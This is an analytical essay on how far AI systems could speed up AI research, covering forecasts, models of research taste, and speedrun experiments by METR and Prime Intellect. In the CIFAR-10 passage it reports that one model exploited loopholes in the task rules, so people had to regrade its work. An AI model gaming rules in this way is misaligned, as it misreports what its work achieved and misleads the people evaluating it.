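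The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the 18% to forecasters in general, but it is the superforecasters' figure. Their estimate more than doubled under the assumption, while the experts' hardly changed. Assuming instead that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers had a much larger effect on the experts, who then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. Assuming that AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference to either group, because many respondents already expected this by 2027.

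The experts apparently saw a big difference between outperforming researchers on a month-long project and replacing them. Choosing which projects to pursue could be part of that difference. But the pilot did not compare AI at the level of the median researcher with AI at the level of the best, so it offers only indirect evidence about which level matters more.

The deadline also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027. If AI reached a milestone only at the end of 2027, and progress that year was normal, 2028 would need five years' worth of progress. A respondent could therefore expect automation to speed up progress enormously and still give a low probability.

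The threshold is fairly modest compared with some forecasts. Effective compute includes growth in actual computing power, which both groups thought unlikely to accelerate much. If half of progress comes from that growth and it continues at the same pace, a threefold acceleration overall requires a progress multiplier of five. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI that was superhuman only at coding to provide that multiplier.

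### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Apart from the METR pilot, each of these exercises had five to 12 respondents. The small samples matter more because these respondents were not chosen at random. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends, and Forethought used its interviewers' professional contacts. Forethought says its interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade.

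The answers can depend on who is asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be close to very good at AI research, which would make taste a small final step. Company researchers know more about how their employers work, but they are not necessarily neutral.

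People who choose experiments for a living may overrate the skill involved, and those who think they are among the best have a motive to believe that the best are far ahead. Researchers near the median have a motive to believe that the gap is small. Nobody can correct these surveys for such biases, because nobody knows where the respondents rank.

Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability.

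"How much faster would research go?" has a similar ambiguity. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) distinguished between speed (how long tasks take) and value (how much the results are worth). A researcher with excellent taste may finish no more experiments than a colleague and still learn several times as much from them. Respondents who took "faster" to mean speed would miss most of that gap. With eight respondents, differences in how a few of them read the question could change the median more than any real difference of opinion.

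Companies could check these estimates against their own records of who chose which experiments and what the results were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers at leading companies have an incentive to emphasise AI's growing contribution. It also notes that the most informative data on their work, such as code-change logs and internal productivity measures, remain private.

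## Models that rank AI within the range of human skill

To turn estimates about researchers into a forecast, forecasters must assume how much faster research goes once AI reaches a given human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. Their group, AI Futures, replaced the method with a more detailed model that December. Both versions place AI on a scale from a company's weaker researchers to its best one and beyond.

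### The step from 5 to 25

The AI 2027 forecast has a ladder of milestones, each with its own progress multiplier.

| Milestone | Standard to meet | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The company's best coder, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the staff | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher in every part of the job, with the same speed and numbers | 25 | 19 years |
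| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between median and best | 250 | 95 years |

The multiplier of 5 comes from better use of chips. A company today divides its chips among teams partly because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a team with all the chips instead of a fifth of them would work only about 1.5 times as fast. With near-instant coding, it could work almost five times as fast, so the company could give all its chips to its best project for a while. They estimated that this would speed up progress by 1.5 to 3 times overall. Smaller experiments and less waste would each add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments would add 1.1 to 1.5, while blind spots shared by identical copies of the AI might reduce the total by up to a fifth. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined these guesses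 to get 5.8, then lowered it to 5.

None of these gains requires better ideas, and human scientists would still choose most of the experiments. By this stage AI codes at superhuman speed, so the rise from 5 to 25 has to come mainly from choosing and interpreting experiments better.

The fivefold step reflects more than the gap between the best researcher and the median one. The superhuman AI researcher also thinks much faster and exists in many more copies, so it can put far more thought into each experiment. In an item-by-item estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain from this extra thinking at a factor of 2 to 8, and the gain from better judgment at a factor of 1.5 to 5. These ranges deserve little trust, because they are part of the estimate of 417 that Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected. Still, the two apparently expected the quantity of thought to matter at least as much as its quality.

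The milestones do not include median-level automation, although Kokotajlo and Lifland needed it for their calculations. In their central case, AI matches the median researcher up to three months before it becomes a superhuman coder. Without AI help, humans would need about five years to get from median-level AI to the superhuman AI researcher, with an 80% range of one to 25 years.

This guess also determines how long the later steps take. Suppose ten years of research effort produce median-level AI and another five produce top-level AI, increasing the total effort by half. The next milestone is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years in the table. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19.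 The forecast for superintelligence therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the gap between colleagues at one company.

For AI below the first milestone, superhuman coder, the forecast estimated the speed-up with a smooth curve. An AI halfway to that milestone, measured in effective compute on a log scale, got a multiplier of about 2.2, the square root of the superhuman coder's. AI Futures later concluded that this method had overestimated the speed-up from partly automated research, in part because of a bug. The December model instead calculates the speed-up based on which coding tasks AI can do and which researchers it can replace.

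### Taste times throughput

The December model starts from a product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is roughly how much experimental work the company gets done, and taste is how much value it gets from each experiment. Software efficiency, S, grows at a percentage rate proportional to research effort divided by S^β. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out. At the median value of 0.315, research effort has to rise 24% with every doubling of S to keep S growing at the same percentage rate.

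Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with its builders and set out its equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. For example, suppose AI can do 90% of coding tasks at negligible cost, and the human coders all move to the other 10%. If no task could substitute for another, coding labour would rise tenfold. The model allows a little substitution, so the rise is about 32-fold (10^1.5). But 32 people working side by side achieve much less than one person working 32 times as fast. To account for this, the model takes roughly the square root, which leaves a 5.6-fold gain.

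This labour then has to share a fixed supply of chips. The formula for throughput is

X = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns and measured relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. AI Futures' median for ρ is −0.155. Any negative value puts a ceiling on what coding alone can achieve, because the L term shrinks towards zero as L grows and leaves only the chips. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. AI Futures' 90% range for the rate of progress with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. If the ceiling is 20, near the geometric middle of that range, the 5.6-fold gain in coding raises throughput by a factor of only 1.8.

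Lifland and Kwa disagree about whether ρ should be negative. If ρ is zero, the ceiling disappears, but unlimited chips would also produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff, which Lifland considers implausible. Kwa sets ρ to zero in METR's simpler timelines model and replies that developers with unlimited chips might reach superintelligence within weeks anyway. He adds that the choice hardly affects the results, because the ratio of labour to chips changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period that matters.

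Taste is outside the formula for throughput, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. If taste doubles, research effort doubles, however scarce the chips are. This is the main reason the best researchers matter so much in the model.

### What each level of taste is worth

AI Futures assumes that taste among a company's researchers is lognormal and that the researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. This ratio is consistent with the small surveys of company staff. On a log scale, that researcher is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so s = ln(3.7)/3.09 = 0.423.

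AI replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is an average over the whole research staff. Suppose the AI is z standard deviations above the human median. A fraction Φ(z) of the researchers are below it, and AI workers with taste e^(sz) now fill their places. The people above the AI's level keep their own taste and contribute e^(s²/2)·Φ(s − z) to the average. The company's taste is therefore

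e^(sz)·Φ(z) + e^(s²/2)·Φ(s − z)

Without AI, the average is e^(s²/2), or 1.09 times the median. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the gain from AI at each level, including the 12% and 3.4-fold gains for the hypothetical company of 1,000. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a much more unequal company, where the best researcher in a thousand has 22 times the median taste.

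| Level of the AI's taste | Company taste relative to no AI, s = 0.42 | Company taste relative to no AI, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 90th percentile | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 99th percentile | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 | 13 |

Inequality makes almost no difference to the value of median-level taste. In a more unequal company, the weaker half are further below the median, so each of them improves more, but their work was also a smaller part of the total, and these effects nearly cancel out. For a lognormal distribution of any width, giving everyone at least median taste raises the average by at most about 15%. Top-level taste, however, is worth about four times as much in the more unequal company because the tail is heavier.

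The result depends on whether AI workers take over the work of the researchers whom AI surpasses. Kwa describes the company's taste as the mean of "all remaining researchers". If the weaker half left and nobody took over their work, that mean would be 33% higher when AI reached the median researcher's level. The table assumes that AI workers do take over, which fits Kwa's remark that taste rises slowly at first and speeds up later.

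These gains come from taste alone, but AI with median taste would also be very good at coding. The next table combines taste and coding, again with a ceiling of 20 and s = 0.42. Because of the square root, a tenfold gain in effective coding speed requires about 100 times as much coding labour.

| Effective coding speed | Research effort with human taste only | With median-level AI taste | With top-level AI taste |
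|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 22 | 68 |

When Kokotajlo checked the model with his own settings, AI matched the taste of the median company researcher at about the same time as effective coding speed reached 10. On the figures above, software progress would then be 2.4 times as fast as without AI, with nearly all of the gain coming from coding. Median-level AI can therefore speed up a company's progress a lot, even though its taste contributes little. Improving from median to top-level taste would triple the speed of progress again, regardless of how fast coding is.

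The model also leaves out median-level AI's ability to put more thought into each experiment. In the model, extra copies and speed help with coding but not with taste, so a thousand median-level AIs that spend a year of thought on one experiment have the same taste as a single median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland once allowed a factor of 2 to 8 for extra thinking, but this model has no such factor. If more thought can partly make up for mediocre judgment, the middle column is too low. One commenter on the model suspects that the benefit of thinking longer drops sharply until new experimental results arrive, in which case the column is about right.

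### Who directs the chips

Kwa's main objection to this part of the model is that it uses an average. The best people at a company set directions that others follow, so the top 0.3% of staff probably contribute more than 3.7 times their 0.3% share of the places. Lifland accepted the point. He and his colleagues had planned to replace the mean but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls.

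A rough version of that correction assumes that each researcher controls chips in proportion to their taste, and that an AI takes over the chips of whoever it replaces. Median-level taste then raises the company's taste by 6% instead of 12%, because the people the AI replaces controlled fewer chips. The gain from top-level taste also falls, from 3.4 times to 2.8, because the company was already getting more from its best people. With the heavier tail, median-level taste adds only about 1%, and the gain from top-level taste falls from 13 times to about five.

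If star researchers have more influence than the average suggests, AI at the median researcher's level matters even less, but AI at the top researchers' level doesn't matter more. A company with top-level AI might also change who controls what, which this calculation leaves out.

Lifland also mentioned that these models leave out the possibility that people and AI have complementary taste. An AI that ranks at the median overall might be excellent at spotting a flawed comparison but poor at judging whether a result will hold at larger scale. Working with a good human researcher, it could improve decisions that neither would get right alone. A model that ranks every worker on a single scale omits this benefit, so it probably understates the value of AI below the top.

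More fundamentally, Kwa questions whether taste is a separate skill. Coding and taste might be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones, since someone who plans a big piece of software already makes some of the choices a researcher makes. Kwa's model therefore has no separate term for taste, and it has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

In Kwa's model, AI can do a fraction f of all research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. By Amdahl's law, this multiplies effective human labour by 1/(1 − f), so automating 99% of tasks multiplies it by 100. But progress also depends on compute. In the middle of Kwa's assumed ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.6. Growth in compute contributes more than growth in labour, and each further improvement in AI automates a roughly constant share of the remaining work.

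This calculation does not include the spread of human ability, so it has no point at which AI passes the median or best researcher. The speed-up grows gradually as fewer tasks remain for people. Kwa concedes that superhuman taste could make progress after full automation much faster than his model allows. If the last tasks AI learns are those that need the most taste, the two models may represent the same bottleneck in different ways.

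### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better taste leads to better software, which produces a more capable AI with even better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how fast taste improves relative to how fast further software improvements become harder to find.

In the AI Futures Model, every doubling of effective compute moves AI up the human scale by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Taste therefore grows as a power of effective compute, with exponent m. Lifland's median settings in December gave m = 0.248, so a doubling of effective compute raises taste by 19%. At that pace, AI needs about 7.6 doublings, or 200 times the effective compute, to go from the median researcher's taste to that of the best researcher in a thousand.

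The AI has to cover the same 3.09 standard deviations whether the best researcher is four times as good as the median or 22 times as good. Greater inequality among researchers increases the company's gains along the way, and that extra progress would help the AI cover the distance sooner.

If chips and coding stay fixed and only taste improves, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, progress slows down, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the December medians, this factor is 1.2, because each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by 19% but the next doubling requires 24% more effort.

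The result is close to the boundary, so the uncertainty matters a great deal. In 38% of AI Futures' simulations, successive doublings get faster. In 17%, the loop is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. Progress can also speed up without a taste-only singularity, because in reality the supply of chips keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

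Inequality among researchers has its largest effect here. The exponent m is proportional to s, so a wider spread of human taste makes the loop stronger. With the other December medians unchanged, the loop starts to accelerate if the best researcher in a thousand has more than 5.3 times the median taste. At 22 times, each doubling would take about 27% less time than the one before. The value of median-level taste would hardly differ between these cases, but progress after AI reached the top of the human range would be very different.

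Later evidence moved the estimate closer to the point where the loop accelerates. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland raised the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4. He also raised the speed at which AI climbs the human scale from 2.1 to 2.3, in the model's units. If nothing else changed, each doubling of taste would take 7% longer than the last instead of 20%, and the loop would accelerate if the best researcher had more than 4.6 times the median taste. The surveys, of eight and 12 people, are too small to distinguish a ratio of 4 from one of 4.6.

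Kokotajlo also uses a ratio of 4 but puts the speed of climbing at 3. With Lifland's December value for β, that would make each doubling 11% shorter than the one before. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose a ratio of 4.35 and a speed of 2.69, which also puts the loop past the boundary. The three nearly agree about how much better the best researchers are, and most of the difference between their loops comes from how quickly they expect AI's taste to improve. In December, AI Futures estimated that speed from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, rather than by measuring taste.

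Lifland made his changes because of a then unpublished research taste evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. These experts may not be comparable to the median researcher at a leading company, and the tasks exclude research whose value is hard to check. But if AI reaches expert taste before it can replace a company's coders, AI 2027 is wrong to place coding before taste, and AI would reach median-level taste while coding still held research back.

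The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also corrects an omission that had made the loop too fast. A better training method improves taste only after the company has used it to train a new model. Once AI Futures included the time for these training runs, very fast accelerations became less likely.

### Past the best human

The loop matters only if taste can rise well above the best human level. In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Kokotajlo argues that it can, using "tastularity" to mean the self-reinforcing case. He estimates that the best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile of their profession, and he sees no sign of the distribution reaching a limit. The people at the top have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience as those just below them. If such small differences have such large effects, a population trillions of times larger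 should include people with similar brains and at least ten times the taste of today's best. AI systems can differ from one another far more than human brains do, so their range should be wider still.

The tenfold gap is much larger than the one in the AI Futures Model, where the best researcher in a thousand has 2.2 times the taste of a colleague at the 90th percentile. Some of the difference may be because a profession is more unequal than a single company and because Kokotajlo did not correct for luck. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the larger figure. Under the AI Futures Model's lognormal curve, making a group of 1,000 researchers a trillion times larger would make its best member about eight times as good. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the ability of anyone who has ever lived, which critics question.

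By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher in the December model is more than nine standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by the same factor, this researcher's taste is about 50 times the median researcher's (3.7³). Kwa says he has no idea whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times better. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that far out on a bell curve, so no record or survey of human researchers can show whether the estimate is right. Lifland replied that the model includes limits on taste, so in practice taste grows more slowly than the exponential rule suggests. He considers the rule a good approximation only around the human range, where the survey of 12 respondents gave it some support.

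Even if much higher skill is possible, AI might approach it slowly. Greenblatt, replying to Kokotajlo, thought that it could be somewhat tricky to train AI to have very good taste. He suggested that a company could train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, which is more practice than any human researcher could get. The company could then run only the experiments whose results would be valuable and that the model could not predict. Greenblatt guessed that, with taste included, a tenfold improvement in algorithms might increase the research labour that AI supplies about 20-fold instead of tenfold, though he said he had no strong view on the size of the effect.

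A commenter on the December model argues that taste consists of rules of thumb learned from experiments, rather than a general ability that rises with effective compute. On this view, the rules go out of date as research moves into new territory, so someone who knows from experience which changes help a small model may be no better than a beginner at guessing which changes help a model a thousand times larger. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give AI a head start, but it would need a steady supply of new experiments, and the chips to run them, to keep its taste current.

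If the commenter is right, taste is subject to the same bottleneck as everything else, and the exponent m overstates how much taste can improve on a fixed supply of chips. AI would still have some advantage over people, because every copy can learn from every experiment the company runs, while a human researcher sees only a few of them closely. The size of that advantage depends on how well lessons from one kind of experiment apply to another, and AI Futures' model has no parameter for that.

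## Models in which weaker AI runs out of things to find

Cunningham and Shetty built their model around improvements that a weaker AI could never find, which the AI Futures Model does not include. In their analogy, the undiscovered improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly, but only up to a certain height, while people can reach every apple. More agents clear the low branches sooner but still can't reach the high ones.

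### The apple-picking model

The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the easy improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the hard ones, which only humans can find. With each extra unit of spending, humans or agents find a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements within their reach.

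Suppose 60% of improvements are within reach of agents, and agents are ten times as productive per dollar on those. The human rate is 1, so one unit of spending on humans alone would find 63% of everything. The first dollar spent on agents finds six times as much as a dollar spent on humans (10 × 0.6). That advantage shrinks as the easy improvements run out, and it disappears when spending on agents reaches

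(1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln(13.5)/10 = 0.26

At that point 44% of the improvements are left, compared with 77% if the company had spent the same money on humans. From then on, humans are the better use of money. Spending another 0.26 units on agents would reduce the remainder to 40%, while spending it on humans would reduce it to 34%. Progress also returns to its old pace, because humans find the same fraction of what remains per dollar as they would have without agents. The agents have given the company a one-time head start worth 0.81 units of human spending.

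The head start depends much more on the agents' reach than on their price or number.

| Share within agents' reach | Agents' productivity per dollar (human = 1) | Best amount to spend on agents | Improvements left | Head start, in units of human spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.26 | 44% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 0.007 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.44 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.68 | 1.1% | 4.5 |

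Making agents a hundred times cheaper adds about an eighth to the head start. Extending their reach from 60% to 90% nearly triples it.

Cunningham and Shetty treat all humans as equally able, but their equation can also describe a company that has unlimited median-level AI and a few excellent people. This application depends on the assumption that some improvements are completely beyond a median researcher. The data on physicists suggest instead that enough copies of a median researcher would eventually find the hard improvements too. Even so, the company would switch to its best people once they could find the remaining improvements more cheaply than the copies could.

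Progress after the switch would probably be slower than in the model, where humans find hard improvements as easily as easy ones. In the nanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as an idea borrowed from elsewhere, though the estimate relies on an AI's guesses about how long each contribution took. If agents take all the easy improvements, people are left with the hard ones, and progress could fall below its old pace for a while.

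Each new generation of AI can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so the model implies that progress comes in jumps. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents to find.

In a second version of the model, the improvements that agents find make the next generation more capable. Suppose one generation reaches ten percentage points further than the last. If the improvements it finds add eight points to the next generation's reach, later gains shrink to 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total gain approaches 50 points, including the first ten. If they add 12 points, the gains grow with each generation. Whether agents can keep improving themselves without people depends on how many improvements lie just beyond their current reach.

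### What agents have found so far

The evidence available when Cunningham and Shetty published the model in April 2026 fitted it well. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, sped up a key piece of Gemini's training software by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, left an agent running for two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the training time by 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not yet novel, ground-breaking research. In the speedrun, two of the records credited to AI systems saved 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas the Muon optimiser had saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what an agent could add before it got stuck range from a week to a month of professional work.

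The comparison with Muon is unfair to the agents. Muon dates from 2024, when large gains were still available, and no record by anyone since January 2025 has saved more than 8%. METR found that the agents' ideas were fairly shallow, but not noticeably more so than a random sample of recent human ones. One agent also found a bug that people had missed for months: the code had been ignoring one of its settings.

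In July, METR tested the model more directly by giving six AIs up to $10,000 each to improve a speedrun record from March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve it, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Both made most of their progress early. METR calculated that humans, who cost about $2,500 per 1% gain, would have been better value than GPT-5.5 for any budget above $2,300, and better value than Opus 4.8 for any budget above $3,300.

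Those thresholds are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, they fall below $200, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to between $9,000 and $15,000. The test also left out people working with agents, which is how most researchers now use AI. For the better models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same small gain, even well into the thousands of dollars. Returns declined steeply, but this pattern fits a gradual increase in difficulty better than a fixed level of difficulty that agents cannot pass.

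Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment by an AI company. For about two weeks in the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun in which competitors try to train the model in the fewest steps, changing only the optimiser and related settings. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and got training down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. They relied heavily on methods that people had recently published on the competition's website. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point.

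That result is close to what the apple-picking model predicts, but later AI models have done much better. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models attempted the same kind of task, starting at 3,290 steps, when the human record had already fallen to 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap four of the models closed.

| Model | Gap closed in the first 24 hours | Gap closed by its best run | Length of that run |
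|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

The runs had different lengths, so the third column is not a fair comparison. But Fable 5 found as much after the first day as during it, which is hard to explain if it quickly ran out of things it could find. Still, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Catching up with a human record is also easier than beating it, especially if a model has seen later records in its training data. METR found this kind of contamination when it started agents from an old speedrun record.

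A test on a different task gives clearer evidence that the ceiling is rising. The goal was to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, faster than the existing record of 1.98 seconds. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement with a budget of 100 million tokens each. With the same budget, Fable, a slightly newer model, introduced a technique that shrinks the images and cut the time by 7.6%. It also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work. More copies of the two weaker models might also have found the technique.

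AI has gone even further in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI was good at going through a long list of problems and "knocking off the easiest". AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems Paul Erdős left, and some six hundred remained. Tao expected AI to help solve a few more with each big advance in the models. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so his description is out of date. The idea that better models can solve harder problems has held up better. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can often check it. By contrast, testing a new way of training large models may take millions of dollars of computing power.

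### The case for quantity

Greenblatt, who co-wrote the argument about slow corporations, has said in online discussions that quantity of labour could achieve a great deal by itself. He thinks AI companies would be delighted to have huge numbers of engineers who cost almost nothing, work around the clock at ten times human speed and are about as good as the median engineer they hire. He believes most of the labour in AI research is engineering. He thinks taste matters somewhat, but that plenty of people have it and that companies seem to want fast engineers about as much as they want researchers.

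He claims that such workers could be worth as much as making every human employee ten times faster. That would multiply the labour going into research by ten, but progress by less, since chips would still be scarce. He also points out that the company could reorganise its research around what AI does well. Suppose two lines of research are equally promising, and AI speeds up the first 30-fold but is useless for the second. A company that had split its effort evenly could move everyone to the first line and gain more than tenfold overall, unless the ideas there ran out too quickly, as could happen in the apple-picking model.

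A senior software developer replied that someone has to assign and check all this work. He had never led a team that was more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were experienced. Junior colleagues sometimes took up more of his time than they saved, because they did not understand the situation well enough to make good choices. He also worried that a leader who only supervises loses the hands-on experience that good judgment depends on.

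By Amdahl's law, a limit of five means the senior person still has to do a fifth of the work on every task, specifying the task and reviewing the result. For the limit to reach ten, that share has to fall to a tenth.

Greenblatt gave several reasons why AI could reduce it. A manager with vast numbers of workers can be choosy and demand much more checking before looking at any work. A company can spend a month teaching one AI its code and methods and then copy it, but must train every new employee separately. A manager will also tolerate a lot of trouble from an assistant who returns a week's work the same afternoon. The developer conceded that research might differ from his own field, where mediocre code causes problems for years. A research team can often throw away an experiment's code once it has the result.

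Another critic accepted that fast engineers might double the productivity of a company's researchers but doubted that they could multiply it by ten. On this view, the decisions that matter most are a few large commitments, such as backing the Transformer when many other designs looked plausible. Senior researchers make these decisions by thinking, talking to one another and waiting for the results of big experiments. Engineers can deliver those results sooner and supply more small-scale evidence, but the thinking takes as long as before. The disagreement is partly about whether progress comes mostly from many modest improvements, which Greenblatt's engineers can make, or from a few large bets, which they can only help prepare for.

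### When more attempts can replace taste

Many attempts by weaker researchers can replace one by a stronger researcher only if trials are inexpensive enough. Suppose a median researcher's idea succeeds 2% of the time and a star's succeeds 20% of the time. Eleven independent attempts by median researchers then have about a 20% chance of producing at least one success. If each trial costs $10 of computing power, a company with free labour would hardly notice the difference. If each costs $10 million, replacing one attempt by the star costs an extra $100 million.

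The attempts also have to differ. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance per attempt on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, so it succeeds 2% of the time on average. With eleven attempts at a randomly chosen problem, it succeeds at least once only 9% of the time, and with a million attempts, 10% of the time. This AI and the first one succeed equally often when each gets a single attempt, but making more copies of this one soon stops helping.

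Epoch AI illustrates the same problem with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of them, while a very good one gets them from two. Hiring additional very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

This example depends on the word "same". Suppose the skill lies in interpreting results, and each very good researcher has an independent 20% chance of learning something from any given experiment. Two of them together would learn from 3.6 of the ten experiments on average, which is more than the star would. But if the skill lies in choosing which experiments to run, adding researchers doesn't increase the number of experiments that can be run. Ten experiments that each have a 20% chance of being useful give two insights on average, however many people proposed them.

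A group could still choose better than its individual members by voting. If each voter picks the better of two experiments 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The benefit of adding voters therefore depends on how much the mistakes of an AI's copies differ in practice.

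A debate about an imaginary engineer called Ava, who is among the best at a leading company, depends on this question. One side compares a thousand copies of Ava with a thousand new employees. The company would have to hire from a limited pool, so each recruit would on average be worse than the one before, while every copy would be as good as Ava. The copies could also study different subjects and develop their own ideas. The other side accepts that a few copies would be nearly as useful as a few separate engineers of Ava's ability, but expects that a company staffed entirely by copies would make all her mistakes and have nobody to notice them. It argues that scientific progress often comes from disagreement between people who think differently.

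Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. A thousand Avas could fix a thousand separate bugs without getting in each other's way, but they might produce only a few distinct answers if all were asked for the best new research direction. The speedrun experiments show some of this narrowness. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training code, most of which combined the same few settings in different ways. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

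Poor taste can waste trials even when each one takes few resources. Prime Intellect's agents in the spring often tested a new optimiser without first adjusting basic settings like the learning rate, so they may have abandoned good ideas after an unfair test. They also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When an agent did check in one round, removing components and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps. A person who knew to do this from the start would have needed fewer than 10,000 runs.

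### Bottlenecks among research tasks

So far the comparison has been between workers who do the same job. But research consists of many tasks, and an AI could be excellent at some and useless at others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Jones models how much progress such an AI would bring for a given research budget. Jones assumes that people can do every task, that machines already do some, and that weak performance on any task holds back the whole research effort.

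The strength of this effect depends on a parameter θ. At θ = 1, strength in one task fully makes up for weakness in another. At θ = −1, which Jones considers typical of research, the slow tasks limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. In that case, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators, progress becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

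Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people. Under the same assumptions, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/[ρ(2/3)]², where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. The term is squared because automation leaves fewer slow tasks and also saves money that the company can spend on the remaining ones. If those tasks need rare people, and more money can't hire more of them, only the first effect applies and the limit falls to 1/ρ(2/3).

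| Human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if the company can expand the remaining work | Greatest speed-up if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

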